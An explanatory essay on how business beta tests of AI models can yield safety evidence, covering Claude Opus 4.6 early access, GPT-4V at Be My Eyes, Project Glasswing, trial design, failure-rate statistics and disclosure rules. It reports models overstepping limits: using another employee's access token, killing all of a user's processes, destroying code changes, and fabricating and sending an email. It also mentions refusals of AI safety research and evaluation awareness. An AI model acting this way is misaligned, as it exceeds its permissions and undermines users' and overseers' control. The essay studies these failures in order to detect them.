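# Business Beta Tests of AI Systems as a Source of Safety Evidence

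## What a business beta test is and what safety evidence it can give

In a business beta test of an AI system, the developer lets selected companies, called business testers, use a model in their own work or products before its general release, or while access is still restricted, and learns from the results. The testers want to know where the model does well, where it fails and whether they can build on it from launch day. The developer wants to learn the same things before it settles on a final version. The test can also produce safety findings, which are checked observations that a system caused harm, could cause harm, or broke a limit set by the people in charge of it.

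Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (February 2026) describes one such trial, in which a small group of customers used pre-production versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 on real workloads "days before the rest of the world". Four of them described their testing. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, had experienced lawyers try the model on legal tasks while its researchers ran BigLaw Bench, the firm's own benchmark. At bolt.new, which builds web applications from written requests, staff combined an automated test platform with hands-on stress tests, and at first kept their impressions to themselves to avoid biasing one another. Engineers at Shopify, the online-shop platform, used the model in planning routines they had already built around Claude; one had it translate a large software library from one programming language into another and check the result against the original tests.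 Lovable, which also makes app-building software, ran benchmarks while its engineers did "vibe checks", building things with the model to get a feel for it.

These firms report only on the quality of the model's work. They say it fixed a bug that its predecessor had failed to fix five times, produced better designs, and worked longer without help. Anthropic adds that not all of the feedback was glowing but gives no examples of the less favorable comments, and the post contains no safety findings.

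Favorable feedback from a business beta test can still contain evidence about safety. A Shopify engineer asked the model to move one item from a page into a menu, and was delighted when it also added many details he had not requested. An engineer at a bank might have complained about the same result. Anthropic devotes two sentences of the model's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and safeguards at release, to feedback from a small set of unnamed external customers. Their testing "mostly focused on capabilities and usability", but they also reported "surprising and sometimes unwanted levels of thoroughness and resourcefulness" and occasional replies that switched language. The *System Card* also lists risky action without permission among the model's main weaknesses. Anthropic's safety staff were quite possibly worried by the same trait that pleased the Shopify engineer.

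### Early access, limited release and public preview

Early access means that selected outsiders use a model before its general release. The Opus 4.6 trial was one example, but such trials can be much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners. In a limited release, approved organisations have continuing access to a model that is not generally available, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Early access ends at general release, but a model in limited release may have no general release planned.

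A public preview gives the provider less control over testing. Microsoft describes preview models as early-stage models that may change often or disappear without notice. It distinguishes them from experimental models, which are less developed, and from generally available models, which have established reliability and support. A customer's administrator decides whether to turn on a preview model and for whom, so the provider does not choose its testers and may never learn what most of them did. Microsoft also advises customers not to use preview models for production work. Customers who follow this advice will see how the model behaves on test material, which is much less informative than seeing how it behaves on a live customer account.

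Business betas of language models date back to at least June 2020, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 in a private beta to companies such as Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit. OpenAI said it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology. It kept a waiting list until November 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021). In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had prepared mainly for political disinformation but then encountered spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, which had been less prominent in its risk assessments. For GPT-4, Fortune (2023) named Stripe, Khan Academy and Duolingo among the launch partners. Stripe, a payments company, had listed 50 possible uses and judged 15 of the prototypes strong candidates, according to Mobile Magazine's *OpenAI launches its new multimodal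 AI GPT-4*.

### Red teaming, institute tests and the developer's own use

Red teamers deliberately try to make a system fail, while business testers use it to try to get their work done. OpenAI used both red teaming and business testing in 2023 on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, so the results can be compared.

The business tester was Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Nearly 200 of its users tried the model from March to early August. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that they complained of basic errors stated with great confidence; the model told one user about a dish that was not on the menu. They also repeatedly asked for descriptions of people's faces, which raised problems of privacy and bias, and OpenAI began to design a way for the product to describe a face without naming the person. The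 red teamers, who were outside experts, found that the model gave instructions for making a dangerous drug, misjudged left and right on medical scans, and missed the modern meaning of a hate symbol. Both groups found that the model made false statements in a confident tone. Red teaming shows what can happen when somebody tries to make a model fail, while a business trial shows problems that arise in ordinary use, such as the demand for face descriptions, which came from people who needed the feature and which an attacker would have had little reason to raise.

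Early access can produce safety evidence, provided the developer looks for it. Instead of only waiting for complaints, OpenAI examined a sample of traffic from over a thousand alpha testers for three uses: identifying people, seeking medical advice and solving CAPTCHAs. It used the results to refine its evaluations.

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Opus 4.6 before release, and CAISI's tests included biological and cyber risks. Some of what an institute finds would never come up at a law firm. For instance, Anthropic notes that earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with research on AI safety, and that this was especially common in the British institute's tests. Developers also use "early access" to describe access for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Early access for safety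 testing*, which involved no business use, invited safety researchers to build new evaluations or demonstrate dangerous capabilities under controlled conditions, in addition to red teaming and the institutes' work.

The practice most similar to a business beta test is the developer's own use of its model. Anthropic tries every new model on its own work first. With Opus 4.6, it asked staff several times for reports of concerning or surprising behaviour and received hundreds of observations. In one case, the model needed to log in to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, but could not, so it searched an internal system, found another employee's access token and used it. In another, a process it had started appeared to be broken, and it shut down every process the user had running. In a third, it destroyed changes that a user had made to some code. Anthropic also had an older model screen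 about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, and this turned up more incidents of the same types.

Anthropic's staff reported much more than the customers, who contributed two sentences. Staff had more time and could presumably show Anthropic everything. Anthropic also asked them to report worrying behaviour, while the customers concentrated on how good the model was. The published record doesn't show what the customers would have reported if asked the same question.

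METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It quotes Anthropic's claim that its alignment assessment drew on "monitoring of internal and external pilot usage". Anthropic's published analysis of external pilot use covers conversations from the Claude website and app that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged. It contains no results from Harvey or Shopify, though a reader could take "external" to mean the business testers.

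Pilot use has an advantage over laboratory tests, where a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Anthropic cites real behaviour in pilot deployments as one reason to think that evaluation awareness did not hide important problems in Opus 4.6. Business testers can provide this kind of evidence only when they use the model for ordinary work. During a few days of early access, they mostly run benchmarks and try their hardest problems, which may look a lot like a test to the model.

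### Findings about the model and findings made with it

The stolen token, the dead processes, the lost changes and any leaks of confidential data are findings about the model. They show how it behaves, especially what it does without being asked.

The bug at bolt.new is a different kind of finding, because it was made with the model and the defect lay in a developer's code. Opus 4.6 traced a faulty chart to eight searches that fired at the same moment and to further queries that bypassed a rate limit. The security equivalent is finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Dubach, writing on a personal blog, gives a second-hand figure of over 500 previously unknown flaws that Opus 4.6 found in open-source code before release. Anthropic confirms that it uses the model to find and patch such flaws, and that it built six new detectors for cyber misuse because these strengths can be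 put to "dangerous as well as beneficial uses".

Vulnerabilities that a model finds during a beta test are evidence of its capability, which could help attackers as well as defenders. They are not evidence of whether the model follows its instructions. A report that "testers found 500 vulnerabilities" can therefore be misread as meaning that the AI system has 500 faults, or as proof that it makes the world safer. If the model deletes a file it shouldn't have, that is evidence of poor conduct but little evidence of skill. When a model exceeds its instructions, the developer can retrain it or the customer can narrow its permissions. When a model is very good at finding flaws, someone has to decide who should have access to it and who monitors what they do with it.

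Some incidents contain both. In the GitHub case, the model found a misplaced token, which takes some skill, and then used it when it should not have. A careful report would record finding the token and using it as separate findings.

### From one unapproved email to a repeatable test

A single incident becomes much more useful once other people can reproduce it. An evaluation makes this possible because it is a repeatable test with fixed inputs and a fixed grading method. A benchmark is an evaluation built to compare several models, often by someone other than the developer. An invented example shows how a trial can contribute to either.

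Suppose an insurer joins an early access trial of an agent, a model that acts through software tools. The agent drafts emails to customers about their claims, and a claims handler must approve each one before it goes out. A customer then calls to thank a handler for an email the handler has never seen. The handler finds it in the sent folder. The agent had sent it without approval, and in it had promised to pay for a burst pipe.

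The handler saves the email and the full record of the session, along with the time, the model version and the agent's instructions. Many users would not bother. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, says that user feedback exposes problems nobody foresaw, but that it is sparse and self-selected and rarely explains why something failed. She passes the material to the colleague who runs the trial, and he checks the more ordinary explanations first. Another handler may have clicked "approve", or the insurer's own software may never have asked for approval, in which case the model would not be at fault. He rules out both using the logs. He now has a safety finding, which he sends to the developer without the customer's name and policy number.

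The developer's staff rebuild the situation with a fictitious customer and a mail server that delivers to nobody. They then run the agent many times, because a few runs can easily miss the problem. If the agent sends unapproved mail in one run out of twenty, there is about a 60% chance that it will send none in ten runs.

Once the failure recurs, the staff write it up as a task, which Anthropic defines as a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at the task is a trial, and the logic that scores it is a grader. Here the grader can be a few lines of code that read the mail server's log and fail the agent if a message left before an approval arrived. The score depends on the outcome, meaning the state of things at the end, and not on the agent's own statement that it is "awaiting approval". Anthropic also recommends that a task be clear enough for two experts to reach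 the same verdict independently, and that developers test both the cases where a behaviour should occur and those where it should not. So the staff add a second task, in which the handler has approved the email and the agent should send it. Without this second task, a model that never sent anything would get full marks. The staff can run both tasks on every later checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to see whether the fault has gone or come back.

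Anthropic did much the same with Opus 4.6, though it started from early anecdotes, including some from its own staff, of the model doing more than it should. Anthropic then built new evaluations to measure this tendency. In one task, the model had to forward an email that was not in the user's inbox, and it sometimes wrote the email itself, with made-up contents, and sent it. Unlike earlier models, it kept using such unapproved workarounds in these tests even when its instructions discouraged them.

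## Choosing the testers, the model version and the length of the trial

A developer decides much of what a trial can reveal before it starts, by choosing how many firms to invite and from which sectors, how long the trial will last, which version of the model the testers will use, and whether its usual safeguards will be running. In the invented example, the insurer found out about the unapproved email because a customer called to thank somebody for it. A three-day trial might have ended before that call, and if the developer had invited only software companies, no one would have used the agent for claims letters.

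The right choices depend on the purpose of the trial. A developer that wants to find faults while it can still fix them needs an early version and testers who give a lot of feedback. To estimate how often a fault will occur after launch, it needs a version close to the final product and testers who resemble the eventual customers.

### Project Glasswing, a long and restricted trial

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release for defensive security work, is a useful case because Anthropic has published a good deal about which organisations it admitted and why. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of April 7, names eleven outside partners. All are large technology or security companies, such as Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike, except for a bank, JPMorganChase, and a non-profit, the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical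 software also received the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Partners could use it only for defensive work, including simulated attacks on their own systems. Many partners had by then had the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, so cost was unlikely to deter anyone at first.

Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available. In a May update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), it reported about 50 partners and explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to keep people from misusing such a model.

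On June 2, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had not covered well: power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, were among those with access. Every new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

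Choosing partners this way is sensible for deciding who should get a head start in fixing their software, but it is a poor way to sample businesses because it favours organisations with enormous reach and professional security staff. Anthropic never claimed that the partners were a sample. This matters only when somebody wants to use their experience as evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere.

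Anthropic did not list its security requirements in June. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced in October that Anthropic was merging Glasswing into that programme, which gives vetted security professionals its models with fewer automatic blocks. The merged programme's rules give some idea of what such requirements involve. Glasswing members move to the top tier, Specialized Access, and they need no new approval for models they already use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). According to the help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), new applicants for that tier must attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, replace their access keys at least every seven days, control outbound network traffic, run background checks and manage their staff's devices. Anthropic reviews each application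 together with the US government. No more than 25 people per organisation may use the model at this level.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, has much lighter requirements. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Developers of other models could copy this arrangement for ordinary business trials, with light checks for a model that drafts letters and heavy ones for a model that can break into a bank's computer systems. But strict checks would lose some evidence, because they keep out the small firm with one overworked IT manager, whose mistakes with the model might be the most instructive.

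### How many firms, and from which sectors

A small trial lets the developer's staff talk to every tester, help with the set-up and go through a puzzling session line by line. It also lowers the risk of a leak. Giving outsiders access takes staff time whatever the size of the trial. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main burdens of giving safety evaluators more access, and suggests that developers appoint one person to coordinate the work. The same advice suits business trials. In a trial with five firms, one coordinator can know them all. With nearly 200, the number of early-access partners OpenAI had for GPT-5.5, staff will depend on forms, logs and automatic sorting, and can easily miss a badly worded complaint.

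Trials with many firms cover more kinds of software, company rules and customers, and they produce stronger statistical evidence than the same number of sessions at a few firms. A developer who can afford it might collect short reports from a wide group of firms and keep in close contact with a dozen.

To choose sectors, the developer can list customers' probable uses of the model after launch and mark those where an error would do the most harm. Several firms should test each important use, because if only one hospital takes part, nobody can tell whether a problem is common to hospitals or specific to that one. Glasswing's first group consisted largely of organisations that make software, and two months later Anthropic was already filling gaps by adding organisations in water and healthcare.

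It would also help to invite a few firms that are not enthusiasts, such as one that tried the previous model and gave it up. Such a firm is more likely to notice remaining problems and less likely to work around them without telling anyone.

### Days or months

Developers seldom publish how long business testers had a model. Harvey, Shopify and the others had Opus 4.6 for days before its release, Be My Eyes users had GPT-4V for about five months, and the first Glasswing partners have had access for half a year. Figures for outside safety evaluators are easier to find. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, gathers them from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude did much of the research and miclchen only spot-checked it, so the figures are just a guide.

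| Model and release | Evaluator | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
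| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most such evaluations. Of the listed evaluators, METR came closest to this, receiving GPT-5 four weeks before release. The list includes only evaluators whose access periods were published. A tester who gets a model seven days before launch may also have much less than seven days to work on it.

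Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators given one to three weeks can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second version two days later. It declined to give a formal assessment because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop. A longer testing period may delay the release, and the developer has to supervise the work for longer.

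Business testers also need time to connect the model to their own software and persuade their lawyers and security staff to allow it, so ordinary work starts late. Some errors surface only when the accounts close at the end of the month, or when a customer opens a letter. Supervision probably changes during the trial as well. A claims handler who reads every draft in the first week may only glance at drafts in the tenth, when conditions are much closer to those after launch.

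Glasswing revealed a problem that a trial of a few days could hardly have shown and that a benchmark of flaw-finding would have missed. Once Anthropic and its partners were finding flaws very quickly, checking, disclosing and repairing them became the slowest part of the work. Several volunteer maintainers of open-source software told Anthropic that they were short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down its reports.

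A few days may be enough to find crashes, broken connections and gross errors, but several weeks of ordinary work seem a reasonable minimum for an agent that acts inside a firm's own procedures. Developers with a fixed release date can let a few firms begin early and continue after launch, since finding a fault in the second month still helps with the next version. In any trial, they should record the number of working sessions, which is a much better measure of the amount of testing than the dates.

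### An early checkpoint or the release candidate

Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to fix problems. If testers find in the first week that an agent sends mail without approval, staff can still retrain it. If they are testing the release candidate, the version the developer intends to ship unless something goes wrong, the remaining remedies are mostly filters, narrower permissions or a delay.

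Findings from an early checkpoint may not hold for the final model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a great deal even within the 20 business days that the European code recommends. Retraining may remove a fault that the testers found, and it may also introduce new ones. A clean report on a checkpoint from six weeks ago is therefore weak evidence about today's model, but a serious fault in that checkpoint is still a good reason to look for the same fault in today's model.

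Published evaluations differ in which model versions they tested. According to miclchen, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, while SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The red teamers of GPT-4o worked from early March 2024 until after the release in May, on a series of snapshots with training and safeguards at different stages of completion. Testing a series shows whether a fault is getting better or worse. It also makes failure rates hard to calculate, because ten failures spread over four versions do not give the rate for any one version.

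A business trial can deliberately use two versions of the model. The firms first work freely with an early checkpoint. The developer turns the problems they report into tasks, fixes what it can and then gives the same firms the release candidate. They repeat those tasks on it and continue their ordinary work. Only sessions with the release candidate count towards an estimate for launch. Every session record has to include the version, and testers have to know when it changes, since otherwise they may attribute a new behaviour to their own instructions. The developer should also keep the early checkpoint running for a while so that staff can reproduce the failures reported on it.

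### Safeguards on or off

Many safeguards sit outside the model, such as classifiers, which automatically block dangerous requests or replies. Help Net Security describes an experiment that Anthropic ran for the Cyber Verification Program, which shows how much these filters can change a test's result. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten challenges from CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyberattacks, five times each. With the safeguards that the general public gets, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. At the Defense Access level, they intervened in 46 attempts, and the model completed the other four. At the next level up, Red Team Access, they intervened in none, and the model completed 34, or 68%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a similar success rate, 67.6%, for the model without safeguards.

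One model thus scored 0%, 8% or 68%, depending on the safeguards around it. The tasks were attacks, which these filters are meant to stop, and the gap would be much smaller for a task like drafting invoices. But a trial report is hard to interpret if it omits the safeguard settings, and pooling results from firms with different settings mixes different products. Settings can differ even within a single programme. The power companies that joined Glasswing in June move to the top tier, whereas Anthropic advises most critical infrastructure operators who apply now to choose Defense Access.

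Testing with safeguards off shows what the model is inclined and able to do, and so what would happen if an attacker bypassed the filters. Charnock and colleagues favour this for specialists, because filters can hide a dangerous ability. Testing with safeguards on shows what customers will meet, including refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic warns that even approved security staff may find the filters blocking work that the programme allows. A trial without filters would not show how often this happens.

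For most business testers, the safeguards that the developer plans to ship are the better choice, because the testers work on live accounts and neither they nor their customers have agreed to less protection than usual. A compromise is to let the filters run without blocking anything. Glasswing apparently did this, with classifiers that monitored the partners' sessions for misuse but did not interrupt them, according to *Project Glasswing*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card. If the developer also records what the filters would have blocked, it can count false alarms without disrupting anyone's work. This compromise suits a small group of vetted partners. In a trial with many firms and light checks, a dangerous request would be stopped only if a person happened to be watching.

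The settings also include the agent's permissions. If every firm in a trial has turned off the agent's ability to send email, the trial provides no evidence about whether the agent would send email without approval.

### How business testers differ from other users

The developer chooses whom to invite, and probably thinks first of good customers. The firms that accept have time and engineers to spare. Inside each firm, the keenest employees volunteer and pick tasks where they expect the model to be useful. Each step makes the testers less like the people who will use the model a year later, many of whom will never have asked for it. Skilled testers write clearer instructions and catch errors sooner, so the same fault in the model is less likely to cause a severe failure.

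Many testers also have business ties to the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners of Glasswing, and all three sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services. Others received free use. miclchen similarly notes that GPT-5's red teamers included a team from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. These ties do not make a report false, and an investor may have every reason to want faults found before launch. But such ties may make public praise less reliable, and a firm that hopes to be invited again may keep its complaints mild.

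These differences matter most for three kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, which rarely appears in a business trial. Companies that have passed an identity check and signed a contract seldom ask for help with fraud, and a dishonest employee is unlikely to attempt it in a closely watched trial. If a trial records no misuse, the developer learns that its admission checks worked but learns very little about what criminals could do with the model, so red teamers have to supply that evidence.

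Vulnerable consumers, such as lonely teenagers or confused pensioners, will not appear in the session records because they do not work at the firms testing the model. The Cyber Verification Program's approval covers only a firm's own internal work unless Anthropic separately approves a service for customers, and it does not yet accept products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. A trial can reach consumers, as the one at Be My Eyes did. A developer that plans to sell to consumer businesses should have at least some testers whose customers talk to the model, with those customers' consent.

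Beta tests tend to miss rare disasters because they include too few sessions. A failure that occurs once in a million sessions probably won't occur in a trial of 50,000, however well the developer has chosen the firms.

Business testers can show better than almost anyone how an agent goes wrong in the middle of real work. It may update the wrong customer's record because two customers share a name, or follow a procedure that the firm abandoned years ago but never deleted. Errors like these depend on details that a real firm already has, such as muddled data, old tools and exceptions that only one employee remembers. A test author would have to know about these details to include them.

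Real tasks can differ widely from the expected ones, as they did at one Glasswing partner, a bank. An attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, which Mythos Preview helped the bank detect and stop. Anthropic had introduced the programme as a search for software flaws, and an evaluation written for that purpose would hardly have included phone calls to a bank. Anthropic presents the case as a success and does not mention how many honest transfers the model flagged, if any, a figure the bank's report could usefully include.

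### What it means when nobody reports a failure

Suppose that 200 firms run 250 sessions each and nobody reports a severe failure. Even after 50,000 clean sessions, the true failure rate could still be above zero. If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n sessions is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 50,000 sessions, the upper 95% bound is therefore about 0.006%, or six failures in 100,000 sessions. If the true rate were higher, a trial of this size would have no failures less than one time in twenty.

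The sessions are not fully independent, however. Those at one firm share the same software, instructions and staff, so 250 of them provide less information than single sessions at 250 different firms. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of sessions per firm and r is the correlation between sessions at the same firm. With 250 sessions per firm, even a correlation of 0.05 gives a design effect of 1 + 249 × 0.05 = 13.45. Dividing 50,000 by 13.45 gives an effective sample of about 3,700, which raises the bound to about 0.08%.

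The same formula helps in choosing between recruiting more firms and running longer trials. A firm can add at most 1/r to the effective sample, however many sessions it runs. Here that limit is 20, and a firm has already added 18.6 after 250 sessions.

| Firms | Sessions per firm | All sessions | Effective sample | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 | about 980 | about 0.31% |
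| 200 | 250 | 50,000 | about 3,700 | about 0.08% |
| 200 | 500 | 100,000 | about 3,850 | about 0.08% |
| 400 | 125 | 50,000 | about 6,900 | about 0.04% |

Doubling the number of sessions at 200 firms barely changes the bound, while spreading the original 50,000 sessions over 400 firms nearly halves it. A programme of Glasswing's original size, with about 50 partners, could therefore run for a very long time and still provide little evidence about rare failures. This calculation ignores faults that take time to appear, and long trials are still worthwhile for finding those.

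Some failures go unreported because nobody notices them or because they embarrass the person who would have to report them. If the developer hears of only one severe failure in five, the bound has to be five times as high, or about 0.4%. The factor of five is a guess, but incomplete reporting is normal even when the news is good. Anthropic based its latest count of the software flaws found under Glasswing on a survey that covered only some of the partners and, according to ETV Bharat, 33 reports. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* notes that the company expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Those partners were reporting successes, and a manager whose agent has deleted customer records has less reason to report it.

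If customers run ten million sessions in the first week after launch, a rate of 0.006% would mean 600 severe failures, 0.08% about 8,000, and 0.4% about 40,000. The same clean trial is compatible with all three rates, depending on the assumptions.

The result depends on several assumptions that should be reported with it. The calculation treats the 200 firms as a random sample of future customers, which they are not. It also assumes that every firm ran the same number of sessions, that the correlation is known, and that the model and its safeguards did not change during the trial. The factor of five applies if one firm in five reports everything and the others report nothing. If the missing reports were scattered at random across all the firms, the bound would rise by less.

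The clustering adjustment is approximate, because statisticians devised the design effect for survey averages, not for counts of zero. Another common method, the beta-binomial model, gives each firm its own failure rate and produces a bound of about 0.03% from the same figures, before any allowance for missing reports. In the extreme case where all the sessions at a firm had the same outcome, the trial would amount to 200 observations and the bound would be 3/200, or 1.5%. A developer can estimate the correlation from minor failures, which are common enough to count, though severe ones may cluster differently. The developer would do better to publish a range than a single figure with two decimal places.

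### Correcting for the mix of uses

Even a trial with many failures to count can give a misleading estimate of the failure rate after launch if its mix of work differs from the customers' mix. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of coding sessions and 0.6% of customer service sessions. If 80% of the trial sessions are coding and 20% are customer service, the overall failure rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 0.6%, or 0.2%. If the proportions after launch are 30% and 70%, the same model has a failure rate of 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 0.6%, or 0.45%, more than twice the rate in the trial.

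Reweighting means doing this calculation before launch. The developer calculates a failure rate for each kind of use and weights it by that use's expected share of sessions after launch. An earlier model's production traffic is a reasonable source for those shares, unless the new model has abilities that will attract different customers. The developer should try several forecasts, since any one may be wrong. In the example, raising customer service's share of sessions by ten percentage points adds 0.05 points to the overall failure rate, so even a rough forecast is far better than quoting the trial's own average.

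The method also means that the testers need not mirror the market, as long as enough firms cover every important use. A developer can invite more hospitals than their share of sales would justify, learn more about an area where errors can do serious harm, and then reduce the hospitals' weight in the final estimate. Uses covered by only a few firms remain a weak point. If three firms supply all the customer service sessions and 70% of the final estimate depends on them, a careless manager at one of the three can distort the whole estimate.

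Reweighting corrects the proportions of the groups but not differences between testers and later customers within a group. If the customer service firms in the trial had better-trained staff than those that sign up later, the 0.6% figure will be too low, and the developer can correct for that only if it recorded something about the staff. Reweighting also cannot produce a failure rate for groups that took no part. If the trial was confined to offices, the developer has to get the rate for consumers from another kind of test or admit that it has none.

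## Agreeing on what testers may disclose

A developer and a tester have to agree on confidentiality before the first session, because a tester that has just found an embarrassing fault is in a poor position to negotiate the right to talk about it. Their agreement largely determines who will hear about a safety finding. Suppose the insurer whose agent sent an unapproved email has signed a contract that makes everything about the trial confidential. It can tell the developer what happened, but it may not be able to tell another insurer that is testing the same agent, and its lawyers might hesitate even over how to explain the email to the customer who received it.

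### What each side wants to keep secret

The developer wants to hide its unreleased model, the price and the launch date from competitors. It also wants to hide the model's faults, partly for commercial reasons and partly for safety, since anyone who learns how a tester got past the model's filters can try the same thing.

The tester has at least as much to hide. An agent's session records can contain source code, clients' names and plans for new products, and in a security trial they also list the flaws in the tester's own systems. Some testers don't want anyone to know that they are taking part. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*, that partners in Project Glasswing feared that attackers would target them. The fear is reasonable, because a company known to be using a tool that finds hundreds of serious flaws probably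 has many that it hasn't fixed yet.

Both sides, like nearly everyone else, want to keep the details of unpatched flaws from attackers. When Anthropic announced Glasswing on April 7, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched, according to a letter from members of Congress that Congressman Latta's office published.

However, outsiders who use the same software or model cannot protect themselves from a problem they haven't heard of. A useful warning can often leave out what the developer and tester need to hide. "Make sure the agent can't send mail by itself" is a complete warning for most businesses, and it reveals nothing about the insurer's customers or the model's design. Software flaws are harder to warn about safely, because naming the affected program shows attackers where to look.

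### The Glasswing dispute of May 2026

Glasswing partners initially signed agreements with confidentiality terms. Findings were to stay inside the programme, and partners passed them to Anthropic instead of to other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Anthropic had said that it would share findings itself. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* notes that this could have made the company a bottleneck. The rule may have been looser in practice, since Quartz reports that findings from American banks with access were also reaching community and regional banks without it.

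In the week of May 11, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and could share findings, best practices, tools and code at their discretion. It confirmed this publicly on May 18. Partners may now inform security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators and government agencies, the maintainers of open-source software, the media and the public. They still have to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, which means giving the owner of faulty software reasonable time to fix it and withholding details that attackers could use. Anthropic's spokesperson told Reuters that there had never been "a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement) and that partners had asked for the confidentiality protections at the outset.

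Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected to the original terms in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His office published the letter in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). He argued that a large utility or hospital with access to the model should be able to tell smaller organisations with similar software what the model had exposed. He asked Anthropic to cancel the part of the agreement that prevented this, suggested vetting the recipients, and urged OpenAI and other developers to do the same.

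Gottheimer's letter can't have prompted Anthropic's decision to change the rule unless he had raised the matter privately beforehand. The published letter has no date, but Quartz, Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* and Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* all place it on Monday, May 18, and Anthropic had been informing partners of the change since the previous week. Computing presents the new rule as a response to criticism. Gottheimer's press release of May 18 states that Anthropic announced the change "following" his letter, and the letter may have arrived before the public announcement. The new rule went further than Gottheimer had asked. He wanted partners to be free to warn trusted organisations, and Anthropic's list includes journalists and the general public.

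Other critics or a competitor may have had more influence. About a week before the announcement, OpenAI introduced Daybreak, its own security programme. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* notes that anyone could request a Daybreak scan of their code by filling in a short form. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026), thought pressure from Daybreak was the more believable explanation. The timing is consistent with her view but does not establish Anthropic's reasons.

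Reports also differ on who wanted the secrecy. Techzine's *Anthropic allows partners to share findings from Mythos* reports that partners requested it and Anthropic did not impose it, while Computing reports that Anthropic required participants to keep their discoveries confidential. Both can be true, because a rule that some partners request binds all of them once it is in the contract. But Anthropic's explanation that partners asked for secrecy accounts for only part of the old rule. A partner worried about its own flaws needs Anthropic and the other partners to keep quiet about them, and it gains nothing from a ban on publishing its own findings. The best argument for that ban is that the partners use much of the same software, so one partner's announcement could expose another.

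The dispute was about flaws the model had found in other people's software, although ITPro told its readers that partners could now publish "any flaws spotted in the AI model". It is less clear whether partners may also publish the model's own misbehaviour, although the word "findings" could cover it. On May 18, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published an assessment saying that the model raised many false alarms, especially when checking code written in C and C++. Partners could evidently criticise the quality of the model's work, but a report that the model had exceeded its permissions would have been a better test of the new rule.

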